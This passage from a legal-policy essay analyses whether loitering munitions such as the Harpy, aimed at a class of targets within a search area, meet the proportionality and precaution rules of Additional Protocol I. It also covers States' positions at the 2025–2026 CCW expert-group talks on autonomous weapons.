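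The military advantage depends on timing as well as the radar. Suppose the attacker's bombers will cross the area at 09:00. Destroying a radar at 08:45 protects them, but destroying it at 09:45 only leaves the enemy with one radar fewer. The ICRC accepts that an attacker who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge each strike in light of that attack. But the larger attack must be a finite event with defined limits, so the attacker could hardly count the bombers' safety as an advantage of the 09:45 strike.

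Sari concludes that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has selected its target, because nobody can assess harm or advantage before then. But Article 57(2)(a)(iii) of the Protocol requires planners to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, so it applies to the crew's decision at 08:00. Sari does insist that planners remain bound after activation, so the practical disagreement is about whether a forecast made at launch can be enough. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, thinks it can be enough only for weapons that carry out planned strikes and do not loiter. According to Bruun and colleagues, States and experts seem to agree that users must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, but States differ on how far in advance users may make the assessment.

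### Estimating how many people are at risk

A crew could begin with the population density of the box. If people are spread evenly and the explosion endangers everyone within 50 m, the expected number at risk is:

people at risk = density × π × 0.05²

The density is in people per square kilometre and the radius in kilometres. The table gives the result for three densities and three radii, all illustrative.

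| People per km² | Within 25 m | Within 50 m | Within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (thinly populated country) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 200 (farmland with villages) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 (city) | 20 | 79 | 314 |

At 5 people per km², about one strike in 25 would have anyone within 50 m. A commander might well accept that risk to hit a working air-defence radar. But the formula counts people at risk, not deaths, and leaves out damage to civilian property. It also relies on people being spread evenly, which they rarely are.

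Suppose the box measures 10 km by 10 km and its 500 inhabitants all live in one village of half a square kilometre. A strike in the village would endanger about eight people, and a strike anywhere else would endanger nobody. If radars stood at random points, a strike would still endanger an average of 0.04 people, because only one strike in 200 would fall in the village. But armies choose their radar sites. If the village is on a hill with a good view and the crew thinks there is a 30 per cent chance the radar is there, the average rises to about 2.4, or 60 times the first estimate.

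An average can also give a number of people at risk that no possible strike would produce. Suppose the box contains ten radars, nine in empty country and one beside a hospital, with 150 people within 50 m of it. If the munition is equally likely to hit each radar, the average number of people at risk is 15, but the actual number would be either 0 or 150.

A longer search makes the estimate of civilian harm less reliable because people move. At 05:00 the country outside the village may be empty. By 08:00, 300 people may have gathered at a roadside market that covers one hectare, and a strike in the middle of it would endanger more than 200 of them. A one-hour search that began at 05:00 would end before the market opened, but a four-hour search would still be under way at 08:00.

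### Judging the worst strike the limits allow

The ICRC also demands that proportionality be assessed in advance for every possible strike. In the hospital example, the crew therefore has to judge the strike that endangers 150 people, and may not rely on the average of 15. This is the better approach, because an attacker could lower the average by enlarging the box. If the box took in 90 more radars in empty desert, the average would fall from 15 to 1.5, but a strike beside the hospital would still endanger 150 people.

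The crew has to allow only for reasonably foreseeable harm, since the Protocol refers to harm that "may be expected" and every attack carries some remote risk of disaster. It must plan for a hospital on the map, even if only one radar in a hundred stands beside it, but not for a wedding party in the desert that nobody could have known about.

The crew must also consider the least advantage a strike might bring, such as destroying a minor radar after the bombers have left. Zając argues that commanders can make such judgements in advance if they give each one an "expiry date". A railway line that matters to the enemy's supplies will probably still matter the next day, but a building may stop being vital to a defence within an hour. In the radar box, a judgement based on protecting the bombers would expire when they left.

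The military drawback of this approach is that one bad location can rule out the whole launch. If the munition can locate an emitter accurately enough, the crew can avoid this by programming zones where it must not strike. Twenty zones with a radius of 500 m would remove about 16 km², or 16 per cent of the box, if they did not overlap. The share of radars put off limits could be much larger, since an enemy who noticed the zones could move radars into them. The approach fails if the crew does not know what is in the area, for example because a refugee camp is missing from the map.

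### Asking a person once the weapon has found a target

The munition could instead send information back and let a person assess the strike. Zając suggests that where jamming or limited bandwidth rules out remote control, a weapon could send its estimate of the harm and wait for an instruction. A munition like the Harpy might send only the radar's position, which an officer could compare with a map and recent drone images. The officer would see a nearby hospital, but not a bus that had stopped beside the radar a minute earlier.

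Sari expects that having a person approve every target would slow attacks down, which matters against radars that transmit for only 20 seconds. Jamming could also cut the communications link. Approval does solve the problem, but only because the crew is no longer setting just a target class and an area.

A compromise would be to require human approval only near people. The munition could strike on its own in open desert but would need approval whenever an emitter was within a kilometre of a mapped building. This would keep most of the speed of autonomous strikes where the risk to civilians is lowest, though its safety would again depend on the map's accuracy.

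### Letting the weapon assess the harm

Zając believes that software could make the first of his three judgements, the estimate of harm. Armed forces already use programs to predict the effects of explosions, which he calls "physics, not ethics". That is true of the blast, but the estimate also depends on who is there. A program may correctly predict that a wall will collapse without any data on whether a family is behind it, and a radio seeker cannot detect them. Zając would have military staff load the positions of hospitals, power stations and similar sites into the weapon's memory. Such sites seldom move, so their stored positions would usually stay accurate, but this method cannot locate crowds.

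Zając leaves the other two judgements to people. Commanders would set a "price tag" for each class of target in a sector, meaning the amount of civilian harm they would accept to destroy one target of that class. They would revise it every few days, and the weapon would break off its attack if it estimated that the harm would exceed that limit. Commanders would base the limit on the general value of weakening the enemy by one radar or tank, ignoring any extra value a target might have at a particular moment. He therefore expects the weapon to be more cautious than a person who knew the whole situation.

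The legal scholar Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment is worth. The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck denies that anyone can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Amoroso rejects assigning such values partly on these grounds, and fears that doing so would reduce proportionality to arithmetic. Zając replies that a torpedo or an artillery shell also takes time to arrive, so its user has to judge the advantage beforehand. He adds that commanders don't need an exact ratio, because he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is usually excessive and that killing one usually is not.

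His reply shows that some judgements are possible in advance, but agreement about 1 and 100 doesn't help a commander choose between 5 and 20. The general value of a target can also disappear, as Zając accepts for abandoned equipment and for an enemy about to surrender. This could happen during a single mission. If the first four of six munitions destroyed every missile battery in the area, a surveillance radar that had served only those batteries might be worth very little by the time the fifth found it.

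A preset limit on civilian harm would be most defensible if the weapon always had to break off when the expected harm exceeded it. The limit would not permit all harm below that level, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to minimise even harm that would not be excessive. If the limit were three people and the munition could wait ten minutes for two farmers to leave, the attacker would normally have to make it wait.

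Sari thinks current AI systems cannot fully automate proportionality assessments, because these require judgements about context and value. He also expects a weapon in flight to have far less processing capacity than a headquarters. Better software would not make up for a lost link if only headquarters knew that the bombers had turned back.

### Holding off when civilians are near

The crew could also program the munition to abort its attack whenever it detects civilians near its target, so that it would not have to weigh civilian harm. Zając points out that such a weapon can wait because it has no crew to protect. It could hold off attacking the radar in a situation where a pilot under fire might have to shoot at once.

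The military disadvantage is serious, as Sari warns, because the munition would abort lawful strikes as well as unlawful ones. A commander might reasonably accept danger to one passer-by to destroy a radar that was guiding missiles at a transport plane carrying 100 soldiers, but the munition would still abort the strike. The enemy could also protect a radar by keeping a bus beside it. The Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but a defender's violation does not release the attacker from its own duties.

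The method fails when the sensor misses someone. A camera may show people in a field but not a family indoors, so the munition would have to break off whenever a building might be occupied. Sari notes that civilian objects are even harder to avoid, because fences, crops or power lines are almost everywhere on inhabited land. Zając would ignore trivial damage, such as one felled tree in a dense forest or a pothole in a country road. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide before launch what counts as trivial, such as whether the loss of a farmer's only tractor does.

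### Choosing weapons, warnings and targets in advance

Sari argues that the duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm cannot be fully met before the weapon has selected its target. But some choices are better wherever the munition strikes. A warhead that endangers people within 25 m instead of 50 m covers a quarter of the area. At 200 people per km², that reduces the expected number at risk from 1.6 to 0.4. If the smaller warhead is available and destroys radars just as reliably, the crew can tell that it should use the smaller one without knowing the target. If each radar required two small warheads, the advantage would shrink, and the crew would have to compare the two options in more detail.

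Warnings are less precise when nobody knows the target. The crew cannot tell the people in one building to leave, but it can tell everyone in the area to stay 500 m away from military radars until noon. Local people may know where those radars are better than the attacker does. Radar operators would hear the warning too and might switch off their radars, so the attacker would lose surprise. This matters less after the first strike, when the operators already know that munitions are overhead. As with recall, the ICRC thinks the attacker may have to use another feasible weapon if only that weapon allows an effective warning.

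Sari thinks the duty in Article 57(3) to prefer the least dangerous of several similar targets may apply when a weapon selects the target, and that people cannot fully meet it before the weapon has ranked the targets. A munition that dives on its first match does not compare targets. The crew can still build a preference into the flight plan by having the munition search the desert first and move towards the villages only if it finds nothing. However, a radar near the villages could keep working during the desert search. Article 57(3) also does not require the crew to prefer the desert if the radars differ substantially in value, as when the one near the villages guides missiles and those in the desert only give early warning.

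### Limits that make a forecast possible

All these methods work better when fewer things can happen after launch. Suppose the crew planned to send six munitions into the 100 km² box for four hours, where they could strike beside the hospital, in the village or at the market. The crew instead chooses 20 km² of desert within the box, limits the search to the hour from 05:00 to 06:00, and launches two munitions. Shortly beforehand, a drone photographs all 20 km² and finds one tent with five people in it.

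The worst foreseeable outcome is now a strike beside the tent. The crew can move the boundary to exclude the tent, or judge whether endangering five people would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the least valuable radar the munition might hit. The smaller area lets the crew check every building and tent. The short search leaves little time for people to arrive, and the limit of two strikes caps the total harm. If the crew can exclude civilians from the area, there is almost no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

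The ICRC wants a treaty to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, the area it covers and the scale of its use, including the number of targets it may engage. The treaty would also allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Existing treaties offer partial precedents, since they restrict booby-traps in populated areas and incendiary weapons within concentrations of civilians. The December 2025 version of the Geneva expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of possible rules, also lists limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements. It asks States to make harm to civilians less likely by keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricting it to military objects, but it does not require civilians to be absent.

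The main objection to such limits is that they remove much of the weapon's value. Amoroso, as Zając quotes him, warns that a weapon barred from causing any civilian harm could become a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Loitering munitions are useful largely because they can wait for a radar to transmit. If a radar transmits briefly once every two hours at an unpredictable time, a four-hour search covers about two transmissions, but a half-hour search has about a one-in-four chance of covering one. An attacker can recover some of that value by using decoys to provoke the radar into transmitting during a short search, as Azerbaijan reportedly did in 2020.

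Zając replies that a ban on all but negligible civilian harm would barely limit the weapon's use in air and naval combat, where civilians are usually absent, and would still allow some use in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. The same aircraft could fly autonomously in those settings and under human control elsewhere. This answers the objection that the weapon would be pointless, but it would still be of little use to an army whose enemy keeps its radars among villages.

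The ICRC's limit on civilian presence is also stricter than proportionality, which permits some harm to civilians. Read literally, the limit would rule out a strike in an area with a single empty shed. States could soften it by requiring that no people, and no civilian objects of any importance, be close enough to a possible target for the explosion to harm them. The crew could then attack a radar in open farmland, but only if they first checked the whole area and kept the weapon's search short enough for that check to remain reliable.

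## What have governments accepted?

The United States has given the fullest public account of how a commander could lawfully attack targets that nobody knew of when the weapon was activated. It submitted papers on autonomy to the Geneva expert group in 2017 and 2018. The next one, the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), distinguishes three uses:

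- **Hitting a chosen target more accurately.** An operator identifies an enemy air-defence missile system and fires at it. The missile compares emissions with a stored library and guides itself to the system the operator meant to strike.
- **Helping a person to choose.** A counter-battery radar works out where incoming shells came from, and people use that information to direct artillery.
- **Striking targets unknown at activation.** An active protection system shoots down rockets that nobody had detected when the crew switched it on. Anti-tank mines in a mountain pass wait for tanks that may never come.

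The missile in the first example uses the same kind of library as the Harpy, but a person has already found its target. The radar box belongs to the third use, where the commander "would not expressly intend to strike a specific target or target group". The United States considers that this use can still be lawful. The commander must intend to attack whatever military objectives turn up, and the weapon must be reliable enough to direct force at them. Activating the weapon must not pose an excessive risk to civilians, and the commander must take further feasible precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruction.

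The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list factors a commander should consider when estimating civilian harm. These include the civilians present while the weapon operates, its performance in selecting targets, and "the incidence of military objectives" in the area. A crew that knew only the manufacturer's test scores would therefore lack information that American officials consider relevant.

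The United States takes a broader view of military advantage than the ICRC does. It counts diverting the enemy's resources and attention, so the radar crew could claim an advantage even if the enemy only switched its radars off. It also seems to let a commander weigh the risk of the launch as a whole, whereas the ICRC wants the crew to justify every possible strike.

None of the American examples of the third use involves a weapon that goes out to search for targets. An active protection system fires at objects flying towards it, and a mine stays where someone put it. The 2019 paper suggests that a new system for attacking forces that enter an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, and might even count as a precaution. But those are low standards, and an attacker who owns a munition with a camera and a data link has to compare the Harpy with that munition.

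The United States also warns that a weapon developed for the first use might cause unanticipated problems in the third. A HARM's use changes in this way when crews who normally fire it at located radars instead fire it at radars they expect to be somewhere in a sector. The 2020 commentaries recommend a new legal review when a planned use of an existing weapon differs significantly from the uses already reviewed.

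Pentagon policy draws a similar line. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This includes munitions that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous and generally faces an extra review by senior officials, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive does not explain what makes a target group specific. A HARM fired at expected radars is therefore semi-autonomous if "every radar of this type in the sector" counts as a specific target group, and autonomous otherwise.

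### The other governments

In 2025 the United States and ten other countries, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, submitted draft articles based on the existing law of armed conflict. Eleven European countries, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, submitted a separate paper on the "human element". No country sponsored both, according to the sponsor lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

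The groups differ less than the separate papers suggest. When the expert group met on 31 August 2026, the United Kingdom said that the human, and never the system, exercises judgement and legal agency. France said it would leave a weapon outside any new rules if a person does the targeting. Both statements appear in the unofficial, automated transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Neither government said that a person must verify each target separately.

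Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully applies and that each State should decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China supports further rules but wants a narrow definition focused on weapons designed primarily to kill people. India wants the definition to mention lethal force and worries that broad wording could hamper civilian technology.

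In November 2023, 164 States in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and Israel abstained. Israel is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the expert group meets, so it could have blocked the group's report in 2026, but did not.

By contrast, Brazil spoke in August for 39 States that considered the rolling text, the chair's draft of possible rules, a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. They included France, Germany, Pakistan and Switzerland. Sri Lanka went further and called for a legally binding instrument that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people.

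### Inside or outside the definition

The December 2025 version of the rolling text by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person sets the parameters of the target. This includes the Harpy, because its crew sets the parameters and the munition then identifies, selects and engages the target itself.

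The version of 5 June 2026 kept this idea but added an exception. A system can still fall within the definition when a person determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". But it is excluded if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that the system will engage.

The two sentences conflict if a group can be a class. A crew that sets the Harpy's library has determined the characteristics of its targets, so the munition falls within the definition. But the crew could also say that it has determined a group of targets, all hostile air-defence radars in the area, which would put the munition outside the definition.

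Pakistan made this objection most clearly. It said that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics, so the second sentence could cancel the first. For Pakistan, "the paradigm case" of what the rules should cover was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for an extended period. Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the words "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that each military objective must be specific even within a group. Bangladesh supported the ICRC's wording because it would require a person to determine the individual targets. The chair read it the same way and refused it, because the word "group" would add nothing if every member had to be an individual target. Russia would accept the chair's wording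 but not the ICRC's.

The chair settled much of the dispute on 4 September, before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system determines what to engage does not qualify. The table shows how the three readings apply to attacks with anti-radiation weapons.

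| Attack | If a group can be a class | Chair's recorded understanding | "Group of specific targets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM at a located radar | Outside the definition | Outside | Outside |
| Missile at a battery that scouts have found, choosing among its radars | Outside | Outside | Outside only if the crew has determined each radar |
| HARM at expected radars in a sector | Outside | Inside | Inside |
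| Harpy searching the radar box | Outside | Inside | Inside |

Some cases remain doubtful. Suppose intelligence shows that a particular enemy air-defence brigade has moved into the box, but nobody knows where its radars are. The attack fits better inside the definition, even though the crew could claim to have identified a formation, because the munition still selects which radars to engage within a class. It recognises a type of radar and would also attack one belonging to any other unit.

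The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do. A HARM can find a radar for itself, even if pilots mostly fire it at radars they know about. The exception, however, depends on what people determine in a particular attack. The most workable reading is that the same missile may not meet the definition for one shot but meet it for the next. Its manufacturer would then have to design and test it for the wider use, because nobody can know in advance which kind of shot a pilot will take.

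### Lethal force and long searches

China's proposal would have affected radar-hunting weapons even more. If the definition covered only weapons designed primarily to cause death, a munition built to destroy radars might fall outside it, even though radars have crews. The chair objected that armed forces often use weapons for purposes their designers did not intend, citing the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which was very effective against tanks. On 4 September he recorded that the group had not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function.

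He did propose adding "with lethal force", which the United States, India and others wanted. Panama, Cuba and Austria objected that the law of armed conflict does not define the phrase. A separate sub-paragraph limits the phrase's effect, because it keeps a system within the definition even when someone uses it only to destroy objects or cause injury. Aiming the Harpy at equipment would therefore not by itself exclude it from the definition.

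Brazil wanted the exception to apply only if personnel also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. It accepted that the exception was meant for fire-and-forget weapons, whose crews know roughly what conditions the weapon will meet, but argued that those conditions may change if a munition can search for a particular target for hours or days, as much as they would for a weapon that picks its own target. Under Brazil's wording, a munition sent to search all day for a known mobile radar could fall within the definition.

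The chair proposed the shorter phrase "and the moment of engagement". The United Kingdom replied that nobody sets the precise moment when mines, loitering munitions or precision-guided munitions will strike. It preferred "circumstances of engagement", which it said would not cover "the sorts of munitions that we already see in use", according to the United Nations' afternoon transcript. Singapore made a similar point about missiles and torpedoes. The understanding recorded on 4 September deals with groups and does not mention time.

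A weapon can meet the definition and still be lawful. Pakistan stressed that the definition neither prohibits nor permits anything, and France added that a system outside it remains subject to the law of armed conflict. A crew that fires a HARM at a located radar must still take every precaution in Article 57. If the additional measures that States attach to autonomous weapons become binding, a crew that launches a Harpy would also have to follow those.

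### What human judgement and control would require

The December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures would have the following consequences for the radar crew:

- A human must assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions.
- The munition must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, so it could not add a new type of radar to its library in flight.
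- People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because the draft allows either, a Harpy without a data link could comply by means of a timer.

The draft's first measure requires a human assessment but does not say whether someone must verify each target. A commander who assessed only a class of radars, an area and a search time could therefore claim to have complied.

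The June 2026 version kept the main measures. Nigeria welcomed its limits on targets and operational parameters, and Singapore pointed out that one paragraph already covered area, duration, scale and types of target. By August, governments were debating how much human involvement the word "control" implied. Turkey welcomed the chair's recognition that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. It also wanted him to restore a sentence explaining that human control does not mean constant direct control.

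Turkey later put on record its interpretation that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that a system may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. It mentioned navigation and self-protection. Turkey did not say that the same reasoning covers target selection, but if it does, it would permit the radar box.

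The group adopted its report by consensus in a session that began on 4 September and ran late. AFP reported that 128 countries supported the agreement (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations.

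In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) insisted that States must not weaken the definition. It also repeated its proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. The December draft is less strict, restricting these weapons only to "military objects", which could include a lorry that an army has borrowed.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

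The expert group had asked the Convention's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its conclusions and to decide by consensus how to continue the work. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented one.

The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 States that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

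The radar crew's legal duties are therefore the same as before the conference. A future protocol would bind only the States that joined it, though even a non-binding framework might influence how States interpret their existing duties. Until States adopt one or the other, any argument that governments have accepted class-and-area attacks must rest mainly on what armed forces have done.

### Does long use without protest amount to acceptance?

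The United States cites "substantial State practice" of using autonomous functions over decades. Armed forces have laid mines, switched on automatic guns and bought anti-radiation weapons, and few governments have called all such uses unlawful. A defender of the class reading could argue that States' conduct shows that nobody has to verify each target.

In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted two sets of conclusions that help test this argument. One covers how to use later practice to interpret treaties, and the other how to identify customary law.

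For treaties, the Commission built on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31(3)(b), an interpreter takes account of later practice in applying a treaty if it establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. The parties must share an understanding that they know of and accept. Not all of them have to act, because silence may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Practice carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. Practice that does not establish such an agreement can still help an interpreter but counts for less.

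The argument from the Harpy faces a difficulty because Israel, the United States and several buyers of loitering munitions have not joined Additional Protocol I, so they are not applying Article 57 when they use their weapons. The relevant practice has to come from parties to the protocol, such as the United Kingdom, which flies Brimstone, and Germany, which has used HARM.

Even that practice is seldom specific enough to help choose between the two readings of Article 57. A pilot who fires a HARM at a radar that is tracking the aircraft has evidence about an individual target, so the shot is consistent with both readings. Only a shot at expected radars, or an area search like Brimstone's, would support the class reading, and outsiders rarely know which mode a crew used.

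Secrecy also weakens the argument that governments' silence shows acceptance. A government cannot accept a practice it does not know about, and armed forces do not publish the settings for each launch.

IAI advertises the Harpy and governments have bought it openly, so defenders can fairly answer that the weapon is no secret. But owning a weapon is different from attacking with it, and a government might say nothing about the Harpy because it believes that some uses are lawful, for example against warships far out at sea. Its silence therefore suggests that the Harpy is not unlawful in every use, but is weak evidence of what a crew must check before launching one over farmland.

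### Practice and customary law

Customary law matters most for the States outside the Protocol. The Commission requires a general practice that States accept as law (*opinio juris*). The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and States must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not merely out of habit or convenience. Failure to react over time may be evidence that States accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it.

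An air force may fire missiles at expected radars because the missiles work and its pilots survive, so the practice does not show a legal conviction about verification. The American papers of 2019 and 2020 are better evidence because they state a legal view openly and other governments could respond to it. But they give the view of one State, although an important one, and do not show that others agree.

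Other governments have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and many have said that existing law requires human judgement or control. Ninety-eight States are open to a new treaty, which supporters of the weapons can cite as evidence that existing law does not already prohibit class-and-area attacks. This evidence is weak, because States often write treaties to clarify or strengthen rules they think they already have.

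The consensus report of September 2026 also leaves the matter unsettled. In it, 128 countries agreed to describe weapons that select targets within a class and to attach conditions to them. This would make little sense if every use were already unlawful, so the report gives some support to the view that some such weapons are lawful. But the States adopted it under a different treaty and without prejudice to later discussions. Turkey expressly denied that its agreement acknowledged any settled rule of customary law, and argued that most of the obligations under discussion had not become customary law.

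Turkey's caution also applies to permissive claims. If scattered practice cannot prove a new duty to keep humans in control, similar practice cannot easily prove that States have relaxed the old duty to verify. The United States is equally cautious about weapons reviews. It reviews the legality of its own weapons as a matter of good practice, but denies that Article 36 of the Protocol reflects customary law. By that standard, decades of launching weapons at unverified individual targets would not by themselves create law.

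### From radars to lorries

Even if States had clearly accepted the use of Harpy-like munitions against air-defence radars, a commander could not simply rely on that acceptance to use them against lorries, because State practice counts only for what it specifically shows. Radars are an unusually favourable class of target. They are military by nature and can be detected by their transmissions, so a government might accept a search for radars and still reject one for lorries.

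The history of automatic defensive guns is an even weaker precedent for an attacker who sets only a target class and an area. In August, Czechia asked the expert group not to include such guns in the definition, and emphasised that they work under strict time limits against incoming threats. That justification does not apply to a munition that has hours to search an area.

Mines are the closest precedent for attacking an unknown target on land. They show that an attacker need not always know the individual target when setting a weapon. But States responded to the danger by adding limits, which differ for anti-tank and anti-personnel mines.

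The United States argues, without relying on practice, that the type of target should not matter if the commander intends to attack only military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough. On that view, reliable recognition of military lorries would justify attacking them as readily as reliable recognition of radars would justify attacking radars. But recognising a lorry's model does not establish who is using it, and decades of successful attacks on radars provide no evidence about that.

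### How practice can lower a standard

Practice may still change what armed forces consider normal, even if it does not change the law. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations, argue that standards for using force emerge partly from how armed forces design, test and operate weapons. This happens outside diplomatic conferences and often without public debate. Their main evidence comes from air-defence systems, where automation has gradually reduced operators to supervising decisions they have little time or information to question. That role can then come to seem like adequate human control.

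The Commission's conclusions give the law some protection against this, because States cannot accept a practice they have not noticed. The protection is weaker where a rule refers to ordinary military standards. In 2019 the United States wrote that combatants must exercise due regard for civilians, and that this should be assessed by the "general practice of States and common standards of the military profession". If most armed forces came to launch loitering munitions after checking only the target class, a commander could cite that practice as the standard of due regard.

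"Context-appropriate" control has a similar weakness, since the context may come to include whatever weapons are already in service. The United Kingdom, for example, was concerned that a definition might capture munitions "already in use". This was reasonable, because a definition that captured every guided missile would be useless. But the British list included loitering munitions alongside mines and precision-guided munitions, and some loitering munitions select their own targets.

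Past launches by crews who didn't look first have less effect on what counts as "feasible" under Article 57, because feasibility depends on what the crew in question could have done at the time.
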